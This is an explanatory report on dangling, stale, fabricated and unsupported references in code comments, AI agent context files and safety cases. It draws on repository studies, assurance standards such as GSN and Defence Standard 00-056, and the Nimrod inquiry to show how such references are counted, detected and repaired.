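# Dangling and Fabricated References in AI-Assisted Engineering Documents and Safety Cases

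## What a reference does in an engineering record, and how it fails

Engineers rarely put everything a reader needs in one place. A comment in a program names the document that explains it, a design document cites the test that settled a question, and the argument that a railway signal is safe rests on reports filed elsewhere. These are all references, and anyone who wants to check the record has to follow them. References have always gone wrong, mostly because files move and web pages disappear. References to things that never existed used to be rare, but they have become more common now that AI systems help write much of this material.

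Suppose a program that sends payments to a bank contains these two lines:

```
# At most 3 attempts. Reasons: docs/adr/0017-payment-retries.md
MAX_ATTEMPTS = 3
```

The number is a retry limit, the number of times the program tries to send a payment before it gives up. The file is an architecture decision record, a short dated note of a design decision, its reasons and its consequences. Some years later, customers complain about failed payments, and a maintainer wants to raise the limit to 10. If the record exists, she can open it and learn, for example, that the bank blocks any merchant who tries more than four times in a minute. She can then ask the bank whether that rule still applies.

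If a colleague has since moved or deleted the record, the reference is stale. The project's version history probably still holds the reasons, so she loses perhaps an hour finding them. If nobody ever wrote the record, the reference is fabricated and no search can succeed. She may not be able to tell this from the stale case, and may conclude that her predecessors weighed the limit carefully when nobody did. If the file opens but contains nothing on how many attempts to allow, only how long to wait between them, the reference is unsupported. This is perhaps the most dangerous outcome for someone in a hurry, because the link works and the title looks right.

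Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), which introduced the format, says that a newcomer who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can either accept it blindly or change it blindly. Here, accepting it means more failed payments, and changing it may get the merchant blocked.

### The documents, and the tools that help write them

Code comments like this one contain many references. *9.6 Million Links in Source Code Comments* (Hata, Treude and colleagues, 2019) examined web links from 25,925 repositories, which store a project's files and their change history. More than 80% of the repositories had at least one such link, often to a licence, a software homepage or a technical specification, and almost 10% of the links were dead. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) examined references to functions and other code elements,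 and found that most of over 3,000 projects had contained at least one outdated reference at some point. Both studies predate the wide use of coding agents, so any rate measured today needs to be compared with a baseline well above zero.

A design document describes how all or part of a system is meant to work. An architecture decision record covers a single decision, in its own file. Under Cognitect's rules, a team never reuses a record's number and keeps reversed decisions in place, marked as superseded. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), a recent restatement, adds that nobody should edit a record once the team has accepted it. Teams that follow these rules give every reference a fixed target, though not necessarily a clear one. Among 1,060 records in 36 repositories, *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (2026) found 59 with the status "superseded" and 283 with no status that its program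 could read. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for storing reasons alongside each code change, argues that decision records cover choices such as which database to use, but that the reasoning behind a module's retry logic usually goes unrecorded. If so, many projects have no record that a comment like the one above could cite.

A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review. Its written description may cite the fault the changes repair or the tests that passed. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is one kind of assurance case; others argue for security or reliability. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form as a hierarchy of claims, the lowest of which draw on concrete evidence. In Goal Structuring Notation, the most common diagram language for these arguments, a circle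 called a solution node cites each item of evidence, such as a test report.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text. It writes by predicting what plausibly comes next, and nothing in that process checks that a file or study exists. A coding agent is a language model that can read a repository, edit files and run commands to complete a task. It can open a file before citing it, but it may not do so.

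Coding agents introduced a new type of document, the context file, which is a text file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that an agent reads at the start of each session. Many context files contain a map of the project, with many file paths. One such reference went stale in the repository of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Xu and Wu (2026) report in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that an instruction to update a document remained in the repository's AGENTS.md for 24 days after the document was deleted.

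### Four terms, and why one count will not do

- A dangling reference is a pointer whose target a reader cannot find where and when they look for it, whatever the cause.
- A stale reference is a dangling reference whose target existed when the author wrote it, and which someone later moved, renamed or deleted.
- A fabricated reference is a dangling reference whose target never existed.
- An unsupported reference has a target that exists but does not say or show what the author claims.

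Some references don't fit neatly into these categories. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked the file paths in context files against the code and found some that used a file's old name even though the file had been renamed before the author wrote the line. Such a reference is dangling, but strictly neither stale nor fabricated. They also found references to folders from a planned layout that nobody ever built. These count as fabricated even though the author was only optimistic, because the term describes the target's history, not the author's intent. A superseded decision record still exists and still contains the old reasons, but if a comment cites it as the reason for a current limit, the reference is unsupported.

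A dead web address in a reference may once have worked or may have been invented, and the two faults need different repairs. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes them by looking up each dead address cited by an AI system in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has no copy of the page, the paper classes the address as invented. For four older OpenAI models, this included every dead address. For OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches the web in many steps before it writes, about 65% of the dead addresses had once worked. A fresher search index would help the agent but not the four models, which need to stop producing addresses they have not retrieved. Because the archive is incomplete, the method also classes a real address as invented if its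 page was never saved.

A check designed to catch one kind of bad reference can also miss another. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched the source code for names from context files at two dates, the day the file first appeared and the present. They counted a name as stale if it was found on the first date and missing on the second. They discarded names missing on both dates as noise, which most of them probably were, since the search pattern also matched ordinary English words. But the name of a function that never existed would also be discarded, so the check could find no stale references in a project full of fabricated ones.

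Checking that a reference's target exists catches fabrication but not lack of support. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write research reports, then fetched the pages they cited. With the leading models of early 2026, more than 94% of the links worked, but the cited page supported the attached claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. A language model judged support, and uncertain verdicts counted as failures. This scoring was strict, but even a generous correction would leave a wide gap. Tools that publishers might use have the same limit. The five tested in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) match details such as titles, authors and identifiers against databases, so a genuine paper cited for something it never showed would pass.

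### From one reference to a whole document

Studies report failures as a per-reference rate, the share of references that fail, or a per-document rate, the share of documents with at least one failed reference. The two rates can differ widely for the same data. An audit in *The Lancet*, which Badalova and Mayr summarise, checked about 97 million references in roughly 2.5 million papers and found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. That is about one reference in 24,000, or one paper in 890.

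A simple formula links the two rates. If each reference fails with probability p, it holds with probability 1 − p. If the references fail independently of one another, all n of them hold with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance that the document has at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The expected number of failures is n × p.

| References (n) | Failure rate (p) | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
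|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.2% | 0.2 | about 18% |
| 400 | 1% | 4 | about 98% |
| 400 | 0.1% | 0.4 | about 33% |

The first row uses Ghimire and Damian's median of 9 path claims per project and their estimate that 2.2% of such claims are in error. The figure of 400 references is close to the number of supporting documents that Yu and colleagues report for one air traffic control safety case, and the 1% and 0.1% rates are illustrative. A failure rate that sounds excellent for a single reference is poor for a document of that size. A safety case with 400 references would need a failure rate of about one in 7,800 per reference to bring the chance of any failure down to 5%.

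The doubtful assumption is that references fail independently. One renamed folder breaks every path that runs through it, and an author who pastes in one unchecked citation has probably pasted in others. Failures therefore cluster, which makes the formula overstate the share of documents affected for a given average failure rate. In 100 safety cases with 400 references each, a 1% failure rate means 400 failures. If these were independent, they would affect about 98 of the cases. If ten carelessly prepared cases contained 40 failures each, the average rate would still be 1%, but only those ten cases would be affected.

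The data also suggest that bad references cluster. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analysed 100 fabricated citations that the detection company GPTZero had found among 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. If the citations had been scattered at random, they would have been in nearly 100 different papers, but they were in 53. In the computing education literature, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 in 14 papers, seven of them in a single paper. Treude and Baltes counted 230 stale names among 18,048, or 1.27%, across 356 repositories. At the average of about 51 names per repository, the formula predicts that 48% of repositories would have at least one stale name, but they found 23%. This comparison is rough, because part of the gap arises from some repositories having far more names than others, and a hand check confirmed only 32 of 50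 sampled cases.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, used software to flag suspect citations in papers from language technology conferences, then checked them by hand. Of the papers with one suspect citation, 5.45% contained a nonexistent reference. If suspects were independent, a paper with four would have about a 20% chance of containing one. The actual figure was 61%, though it came from only 28 papers.

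Bad references cluster, but the problem extends beyond a handful of wholly bogus documents. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked for such concentration in 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. It found that the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched no known work had risen far faster than the share in which half or more did. On arXiv, a large preprint server, the increases were 3.6 and 0.1 percentage points respectively. An auditor who finds one bad reference has good reason to check the rest of the document, even though most of it will look sound.

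### What each kind of study counts

Repository studies compare references with the files they name, either on one date or across a project's history. Related work measures documentation drift, the growing gap between a system and its documentation. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 63.2% of pull requests written by AI changed code without updating any documentation. Such a change may leave every reference intact, so the figure measures how often references could have gone stale.

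Experiments that ask a model for references count failures in its raw output. Zhao and colleagues regard these rates as a likely upper bound on what reaches readers, because nobody has yet checked the output and removed bad references. Audits of published papers count the failures that remain after authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to remove them, and they differ in what they accept as a failure. Zhao and colleagues count only titles they cannot find anywhere, and subtract the rate at which titles went unmatched before language models came into use. This gives a total but doesn't identify which references were invented. *Testing Our Foundations* also counts a real title with entirely wrong authors. Sakai and colleagues stopped checking a paper at its first confirmed failure, so their result, 295 of 17,842 papers, is the share of papers with at least one confirmed failure, and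 they have no rate per reference.

References are also easier to check in published science than in engineering. Public databases list most of what a paper can cite, whereas outsiders cannot look up a company's test reports. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues suspect that their figures understate the problem in less orderly fields. This is plausible for engineering records, but it is still a conjecture.

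Studies of AI-drafted safety cases count the faults that assessors find in the drafts. Governments and firms have withdrawn reports over invented sources, which shows that such references can get through review. These withdrawals don't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the comparable reports with nothing wrong. In experiments on behaviour, researchers plant an error and observe its effects. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the context file contradicted the code, and counted how often the agent's choices matched the file. This measures the harm an error does once an agent encounters it, but the frequency of such errors has to come from the other studies.

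## What standards require of the evidence a safety case cites

Every line of argument in a safety case ends in a reference. The author breaks a broad claim, such as "this press is safe to operate", into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to settle with a test, an inspection or an analysis. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust, and an argument is the rule that connects evidence to claim.

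### From a claim to a solution node

SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the work of a British association of safety engineers, defines the symbols of GSN. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, contains a claim. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how smaller goals add up to a larger one. Solutions are the circles that cite evidence. Other symbols hold context, assumptions and justifications. The standard's worked example is an industrial press, and part of it runs roughly as follows:

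```
Goal      The press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant
Strategy  Deal with each identified operating hazard in turn
Goal        The drive machinery is unlikely enough to trap hands
Goal          A cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts
Goal            The press design gives adequate protection
Solution          Inspection report
Goal          The press halts safely if someone tampers with the cage
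                  (needs further argument)
```

In GSN, the line between a goal and a solution represents the claim that the evidence is enough to establish the goal. SCSC's standard acknowledges that drawing the line doesn't make the evidence sufficient. A hollow diamond marks a goal that the author has deliberately left undeveloped, so a reader can see the gap. A solution node that cites a nonexistent report hides the same gap, because it looks exactly like a node that cites a real one.

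According to SCSC, authors often work down to a narrow claim and then find that the evidence is missing or, more commonly, doesn't quite cover it. If they can't find better evidence, they should weaken the claim and revise every higher claim that depends on it, which can mean reworking a whole branch of the argument. Citing a plausible but nonexistent report would avoid this work, whether a person or a language model invented it.

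Solutions are not the only elements that contain references. A justification may cite a clause of a standard that permits a method, and a context element may cite the data behind a number. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, give an example in which such a number matters a great deal. They set a minimum average time between collisions with pedestrians, and assume an average time between encounters with a pedestrian. The highest acceptable chance of a collision in any one encounter is then

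time between encounters ÷ required time between collisions

At 70 km/h on urban roads, the assumed time between pedestrian encounters is 10,000 hours. For impacts below 10 km/h, the required time between collisions is 100,000 hours, so the limit is one collision in ten encounters. For impacts above 40 km/h, the required time is a billion hours, so the limit is one in 100,000. If pedestrians actually appeared every 1,000 hours, both limits would be ten times stricter. If a safety case took the encounter figure from a traffic study that doesn't exist, the limits would be arbitrary, even if every test report were genuine and the car passed every test.

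### A chain with five links

The press example leaves one claim open, that the press halts if someone tampers with the cage. Suppose the manufacturer supports it with software that stops the drive when the cage opens. The records might then include these six items:

- Hazard H-3: the drive belts catch an operator's hands. The entry estimates that a hand can reach the belts half a second after the cage opens.
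- Safety requirement SR-12, which cites H-3: the drive stops within 0.3 seconds of the cage opening.
- Design element D-7, which cites SR-12: a switch on the cage, and a controller that cuts the power if the switch opens or its wire breaks.
- Code module `cage_stop.c`, version 2.4, which cites D-7.
- Test report TR-88, which cites version 2.4 of the module and lists measured stopping times.
- Solution node Sn12, which cites section 4 of TR-88.

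An assessor loses something different at each link:

| Reference that dangles | What the assessor can no longer conclude |
|---|---|
| SR-12 to H-3 | That 0.3 seconds is fast enough. The press may meet its requirement and still injure someone. |
| D-7 to SR-12 | That the designers worked to the 0.3-second limit. A later engineer may fit a slower switch without knowing that it matters. |
| `cage_stop.c` to D-7 | That the program follows the reviewed design, including what happens when the wire breaks. |
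| TR-88 to version 2.4 | That the measured times belong to the software in the press. |
| Sn12 to TR-88 | That anyone measured the stopping time at all. |

Only the last failure leaves the safety case with no test report. With any of the others, an assessor who opens TR-88 finds a real document with good results and may see no reason to look further. If TR-88 has only moved, the manufacturer corrects the reference, but if nobody ever wrote it, someone has to run the test, and the press may fail it.

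The references between the records all point upwards, from evidence towards hazard. If nobody wrote a requirement for another hazard, H-4, then nothing cites H-4, and an assessor could confirm every reference without noticing the omission. To find it, she has to start from the list of hazards and work down to the evidence.

### Rules that a link must exist

Traceability is the ability to follow these links from hazard to evidence and back. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-056, 2023) requires contractors to keep records linking each safety requirement to its source in both directions. The source may be a hazard, a failure or a clause in legislation or policy, so the rule covers legal citations as well as engineering ones. Contractors must also record evidence that they have met each requirement. According to a note in the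 standard, lost or imprecise traceability can seriously undermine the hazard log, and therefore the safety case. The 2023 issue also changed "should" to "shall" in every requirement that used it, to avoid commercial ambiguity.

Civil standards have similar rules. DO-178C, which covers aircraft software, calls for trace data, meaning records that link requirements, code and tests in both directions. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, requires engineers to trace each safety requirement to the one above it, to the design that implements it and to its verification. IEC 61508-3, for software in industrial safety systems, recommends traceability between stages of development, and recommends it more strongly where the software must reduce a greater risk. UL 4600, for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case that connects claims to evidence through explicit arguments.

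A trace table can appear to satisfy rules of this kind without any evidence behind it, because a row that lists "TR-88" beside SR-12 looks complete whether or not TR-88 exists. The guidance in SCSC's standard is more demanding. A solution should point to the exact section that supports the claim, and authors should avoid citing whole documents where they can. Reviewers should check that each cited item exists and supports the claim. These checks would catch both dangling and unsupported references, but they are in the part of the standard that gives advice, not the part that defines the notation.

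The step of auditing the evidence is also easy to overlook. The standard's diagram of the review process shows four steps: understand the argument, check its form, check that it is fully expressed, and try to defeat it. Auditing the evidence is a fifth step, which appears only in the text after the diagram. Yu and colleagues list the first four steps in their summary of the process but omit the fifth.

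### Version, access and independent review

TR-88 may exist and still be the wrong report. If it describes version 2.3 of the module and the press runs version 2.4, the measured times may no longer hold. SCSC gives almost this case as an example of evidence that may not be relevant to its claim, and advises authors to narrow their claims when evidence comes from a different version. The defence standard requires contractors to keep their safety information consistent with the configuration of the product they deliver. ISO 26262 and DO-178C require configuration management, which assigns versions to documents and software so that people can later retrieve exactly what an engineer tested. This is harder when part of the product belongs to someone else. Lee and colleagues point out that a company building on another firm's language model may not control when that model changes. After such a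 change, the test report would describe a model that the product no longer uses.

The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to preserve an "information set", the data they produce while developing and analysing a product. The set must be complete enough for others to review and repeat all the safety-related design and analysis. Contractors must keep it for as long as the contract and the law require, and ensure it stays readable as tools change. This is a strong form of auditability, the degree to which an independent person can check a claim from the record alone. For the press, the assessor would need the raw measurements and the test method as well as TR-88.

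Even so, an organisation can discard a cited record without breaking a rule. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online safety manual, includes legal advice to keep safety cases for five years after the equipment's disposal. It lists shorter legal periods for some of the underlying records, such as five years after an incident for maintenance records of control equipment, and two years for records of respiratory protective equipment. Unless the contract sets a longer period, a safety case for equipment with a long service life may outlast the records it cites.

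Independent review is the most conditional of these requirements. The defence standard requires the contractor's safety auditor to be independent of the areas under audit, but the auditor's task is to check that the contractor has carried out its safety management plan. The ministry may also appoint an independent safety auditor, who must then have reasonable access to the information set. These audit rules don't require anyone independent to open every document that a safety case cites. ASEMS calls for independent review of safety documents "where necessary". DO-178C requires it for software at high assurance levels, and UL 4600 requires an independent assessment of the safety case.

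The size of a large safety case helps to explain why. The air traffic control case with nearly 400 supporting documents may run to more than 500 pages, according to figures Yu and colleagues take from Maksimov and colleagues. At two hours per document, one person would need about five months to check 400 of them. Reviewers usually know the system less well than the people who wrote the case, and SCSC says they too often have to do "industrial archaeology" to work out the argument before they can judge it.

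Checking a sample saves time but misses a lot. Suppose four of the 400 references are fabricated and a reviewer checks 40 at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the four is

(360/400) × (359/399) × (358/398) × (357/397) ≈ 0.66

So the reviewer would find nothing wrong about two times in three. She would need to check 211, more than half of the total, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one problem.

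### The Nimrod safety case

People signed off safety cases without reading the evidence long before AI systems could draft them. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the judge who led the inquiry, attributes the fire to fuel that leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, that was supposed to find such dangers.

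Haddon-Cave's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures at three organisations. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was in both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

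The ministry's Nimrod team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later classed hazard H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without reading any of the BAE Systems reports, which broke the regulations and standards of the time. The review traced much of this to a widespread belief that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway", which reduced the safety case to paperwork. It concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the accident.

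The reports existed, and anyone who opened them could have seen that the work was unfinished. The sign-offs were in effect unsupported references, because the documents they relied on did not show what the signatories were vouching for. Fabricated reports would have been easier to expose, since anyone who asked for a copy would have found there was none. But QinetiQ read none of the reports, so it would have missed fabricated ones too.

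The Nimrod case shows that a requirement for independent advice can fail completely while appearing to have been met, so any comparison between human and AI drafting has to allow for human reviewers who may not have read the evidence either. The case is a poor guide to how often human authors get evidence wrong, because an inquiry examined it after an aircraft had crashed, and the percentages describe hazards in one safety case, not references across many.

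### AI-drafted documents under the existing rules

The duties in the defence standard fall on the contractor, whatever tools the contractor uses to write. If an AI system drafts a safety case and invents TR-88, the contractor has failed to record evidence that it met SR-12, just as if an employee had invented the report. The standard also requires the safety management plan to set out, as far as is reasonably practicable, the methods and tools for each safety-relevant activity. That could reasonably be read to include an AI drafting tool, though the clause doesn't mention one. The standard's notes on traceability and information management discuss machine learning only as part of the product. One note allows for the possibility that engineers may be unable to trace a requirement through to software that contains a learned component, and calls for an alternative argument.

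Published comment on language models as authors has tended to be about code. In July 2025, members of a mailing list for safety engineers discussed whether such models would replace conventional code in critical systems. Ellims (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, quotes a message from Peter Ladkin, a safety consultant who has followed the work on IEC 61508. Ladkin wrote that code must meet more than 50 documentation requirements to conform to IEC 61508-3. A model might "hallucinate that it has fulfilled them all", he added, but no human would take the claim seriously. As far as he knew, none of IEC 61508-3, DO-178C and ISO 26262 made any provision for code generated by a language model. He also described work on a new international document, ISO/IEC 22440, but it covers the use of neural networks inside critical systems.

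This is one expert's view, not a regulator's or a standards body's, and it doesn't settle how either would treat a safety case that an AI system drafted from genuine evidence. Ladkin's confidence also depends on someone checking the documents, which didn't happen with the Nimrod. Some regulators are at least entitled to see them. In reply, Ellims noted that legally binding United Nations regulations on vehicle brakes require manufacturers to make specific documents available to licensing bodies, and that these documents closely match those ISO 26262 calls for.

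Lee and colleagues propose a dedicated tool, a "validator", that government assurance bodies or accredited third parties would use to check that each safety case is complete and consistent and that its evidence is authentic. A registry would then store the approved versions so that auditors could trace later changes. The proposal is for safety cases about AI systems, but the same arrangement could serve other products. To verify a document like TR-88, though, the validator would need access to the manufacturer's own test records, which a registry holding only finished safety cases would not provide.

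## Repository studies of outdated and nonexistent file references

Public code repositories are far easier to check than a manufacturer's test records. Anyone can download a project's files and full change history, so a program can look up each reference and, if the target is missing, search the history for it. Researchers did this for web links and function names years before coding agents were common, and they began doing it for context files in 2026.

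### The record before coding agents

Hata and colleagues gathered their 9.65 million links in 2018 from projects in seven programming languages. Only 382,650 of the links were distinct, because many comments repeat the same address, often that of a licence. The researchers requested each distinct link, and 9.1% returned "404 Not Found", which means the web server has no such page.

That figure includes several kinds of fault. Some pages had moved or disappeared, some addresses contained typing errors, and programmers had made up others to illustrate a data format. So comments written by people already contained addresses that had never worked, though the made-up examples are unlikely to mislead anyone.

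The links maintainers most need were also the most likely to be dead. Hata and colleagues classified a sample of 1,146 links by hand and found that 7% of those to common websites were dead, compared with 37% of those to sites that appeared only once in the data. Three quarters of the links to common sites gave only background details such as the licence or the author, while links to rare sites more often explained the code or credited its source. Programmers had revised fewer than a tenth of the sampled links, probably because nobody had noticed the problem. When the researchers sent corrections to projects with dead links, all nine that responded accepted them.

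Links that still worked could lead to content that had changed. The researchers also sampled 372 links to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and found that only 24% of the linked discussions had stayed the same since a programmer first cited them. Most changes were new comments or small edits, but a reader who follows such a link may not find the advice that the programmer relied on.

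In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude present DOCER, a tool that finds functions, variables and other code elements that a project's documentation still mentions after every instance has been removed from the code. They ran it on README files and wikis. In the most popular projects on GitHub, 3.9% of references were outdated, and 28.9% of projects had at least one outdated reference. In Google's projects, which were generally smaller, the figures were 2.7% and 5.4%. The outdated references in the popular projects had been wrong for 4.7 years on average.

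Of 800 popular projects, 82.3% had contained an outdated reference at some point in their history, compared with only 29.7% of 1,907 Google projects. Both figures include some false alarms. When a project deleted a large block of code and later restored it, the checker recorded outdated references followed by repairs.

Tan and colleagues also notified 15 active Google projects of 19 outdated references in their documentation, after checking by hand that each project had a genuine case. Eight projects replied, and four said the documentation was fine. One of the four had removed a build option from its code, but users with several versions of Python installed still needed the instruction that mentioned it. Advice can remain correct after a name in it disappears from the code, so even a careful outsider will misjudge some cases.

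### How DOCER decides that a reference is stale

Treude and Baltes applied DOCER to 612 context files without changing its search patterns. For each file, the procedure has four steps:

1. Extract from the current text everything that looks like code, such as words in code formatting.
2. Search for each name in the source code as it stood at the file's first commit, meaning the first time someone saved the file to the project's history.
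3. Search for the same name in today's source code.
4. Compare the two results.

Suppose a context file for the payments program mentions four functions:

| Name in the context file | In the code at first commit | In the code today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_payment`, still in use | yes | yes | valid |
| `retry_payment`, since renamed | yes | no | stale |
| `refund_payment`, added after the first commit and later deleted | no | no | discarded |
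| `verify_payment`, which nobody ever wrote | no | no | discarded |

The filter for ordinary words that the patterns matched by mistake also removes fabricated names, because the two look the same in the data.

The patterns extracted 29,454 candidate names, of which 18,048 were in the code at the first commit. The check discarded the other 11,406, about 50 times the 230 names it classed as stale. Most of the discarded names were probably noise, and others entered the code later. But if only one in 50 was fabricated, fabricated names would be about as common in these files as stale ones.

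The choice of the earlier date also affects which stale references a check finds. In their main analysis, Tan and colleagues used the date of the document's last edit. If someone renames a function and a colleague then corrects a spelling mistake elsewhere on the page, the old name is missing from the code on both dates, so the check doesn't flag it. Treude and Baltes avoided this by going back to the first commit, but they missed references added later, such as `refund_payment`. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents act on outdated instructions, traced three stale paths that had remained through 2, 13 and 4 later edits of their files, and a check from the last edit would have missed all three.

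Even with well-chosen dates, DOCER only detects names that have disappeared. If `send_payment` still exists but no longer does what the context file describes, the reference is unsupported but still passes the check.

### Names and paths in context files

The 230 stale names made up 1.27% of those found at the first commit. They affected 23.0% of the repositories, and at least half of the affected repositories had only one. Typical cases were a function that disappeared during a rewrite of the user interface and a conversion script no longer in the project.

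In the hand check of 50 stale names, 32 (64%) were genuinely stale, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. If the same proportion holds for the rest, about 0.8% of names are genuinely stale. The true figure could be higher, because the check misses references that authors added later. Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that the method works on context files, rather than as a precise estimate of how common the problem is.

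Context files are a recent invention, and many of the README references had been outdated for years, so the difference between 1.27% and the 3.9% for popular projects in 2022 does not show that developers maintain context files better than READMEs. A fairer comparison needs both kinds of document from the same projects at the same time.

Ghimire and Damian made that comparison for path claims, which are mentions of a file or folder in the project. They started from a public collection of 36,710 serious software projects and kept the 3,346 whose context files named at least one path. A program extracted the paths from the text and from diagrams of the folder structure, then looked for each in the project as it stood in early 2026. It also counted a path as found if it matched the end of a longer one, because a context file may describe only one part of a large repository.

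The program cannot tell a wrong path from text that merely looks like one. An instruction might name a folder on the user's own computer, or use a placeholder. Ghimire and Damian therefore drew a random sample of missing paths, and Ghimire decided which ones the text presented as an existing part of the project. Multiplying the share of missing paths by the share of genuine errors gives the estimated error rate:

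| | Context files | READMEs |
|---|---|---|
| Path claims | 41,090 | 1,857 |
| Not found | 2,182 (5.3%) | 226 (12.2%) |
| Genuine errors in the sample | 76 of 180 (42%) | 35 of 120 (29%) |
| Estimated error rate | 2.2% | 3.5% |

READMEs look more than twice as bad on the raw figures. Much of that gap comes from READMEs that describe the layout of the user's project, which the program mistook for the layout of the README's own project. Among the 453 projects where both documents named paths, the estimates were about 2.1% and 3.3%, which Ghimire and Damian regard as similar.

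They also checked 100 paths that the program had found, and one was wrong. If 1% of the roughly 38,900 paths in that group are wrong, they add about 390 errors to the 920 or so implied by the 2.2% estimate. One error in a sample of 100 is too few to estimate that number precisely, so 2.2% is best read as the rate of errors that this kind of check can detect.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) reports a much higher rate than Ghimire and Damian, who found missing paths in only 28% of projects. It looked at context files in popular repositories and reports that most of those that named any paths named at least one that did not resolve. This held under all three of its readings of the data. Ghimire and Damian excluded common build folders, placeholders and files that the project tells its version control to ignore, all of which can be absent from a repository for good reasons. The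 higher count may include files that a build generates, paths in other repositories and planned files, and the paper did not determine how many of its unresolved paths were of these kinds.

### Paths that were wrong from the start

Ghimire and Damian followed each claim through the project's history, so they could identify the references that DOCER discards. Of the 2,182 missing paths in context files, 445 existed when the author wrote the claim and disappeared later. The other 1,737 did not exist at any time while the claim was in the file.

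Taken at face value, this would mean that 80% of missing paths were wrong from the start. But false alarms are concentrated in that group, since a placeholder never exists either. In the sample, 30 of the 32 stale paths were genuine errors, compared with only 31% of those that had never been valid. The two groups therefore need separate corrections:

| | Never valid | Went stale |
|---|---|---|
| Missing paths | 1,737 | 445 |
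| Share that were genuine errors | 31% | 94% (30 of 32) |
| Estimated genuine errors | about 540 | about 417 |
| Share of genuine errors | 56% | 44% |
| Share of all 41,090 claims | 1.3% | 1.0% |

The bottom row totals 2.3%, slightly above the overall estimate of 2.2%, because the sample happened to contain a smaller proportion of stale paths than the full set. The 31% comes from 46 genuine errors among 148 sampled paths. Given sampling error alone, genuine errors could make up between about 1.0% and 1.6% of all claims.

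The 1.3% is an upper limit on invented references among the errors this check can detect, because it also includes files renamed before the author wrote the line and planned folders that nobody built. Ghimire and Damian list files that "seem invented" as only one of the kinds they found.

For 27 of the 76 genuine errors in the sample, a file of the same name existed elsewhere in the project, which suggests a move or a rename. Some of these 27 paths must have gone stale after the author wrote them, but if all 27 had been wrong from the start, the share of claims with no matching file anywhere would fall to about 0.5%. Invented paths could therefore make up well under 1% of path claims, though a model can also put a real filename in an invented folder.

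References to nonexistent modules were far more common in one group of projects. *The Testability Gap* (2026) examined 59 systems that their developers present as cognitive architectures built on language models, meaning designs with separate modules for functions such as memory or planning. In 25 of the repositories, the documentation pointed to missing code. Of the 186 dangling paths, 159 (85.5%) had never existed in any visible commit, and the other 27 had existed earlier. In 18 of the 25 repositories, none of the dangling paths had existed in any visible commit. The paper attributes this to documentation that describes planned modules in the present tense.

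The 85.5% is not comparable with the 1.3% because it is a share of dangling paths in projects with a known gap between documentation and code, whereas the 1.3% is a share of all path claims in a broad collection. The closest equivalent to the 85.5% in Ghimire and Damian's data is the share of missing paths that were never valid, which was 80%, or 56% after they allowed for false alarms. Both studies still suggest that a missing target often never existed, in which case searching the project's history for its old location will find nothing.

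### How references go stale, and how people repair them

Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 path claims that were correct when the author wrote them. Over a median of 1.7 months, 1,151 of them (2.6%) went stale. By early 2026, someone had corrected or removed 706 of these (61%). In 61% of those repairs, the same commit that moved the code also changed the context file, and only 8% took more than 30 days. The 445 claims that nobody repaired had been stale for a median of 59 days. Developers tend to fix such a reference when they move the code, or else leave it. The pull request is therefore a natural point for an automatic check, and it is when the version of DOCER in *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (2023) runs.

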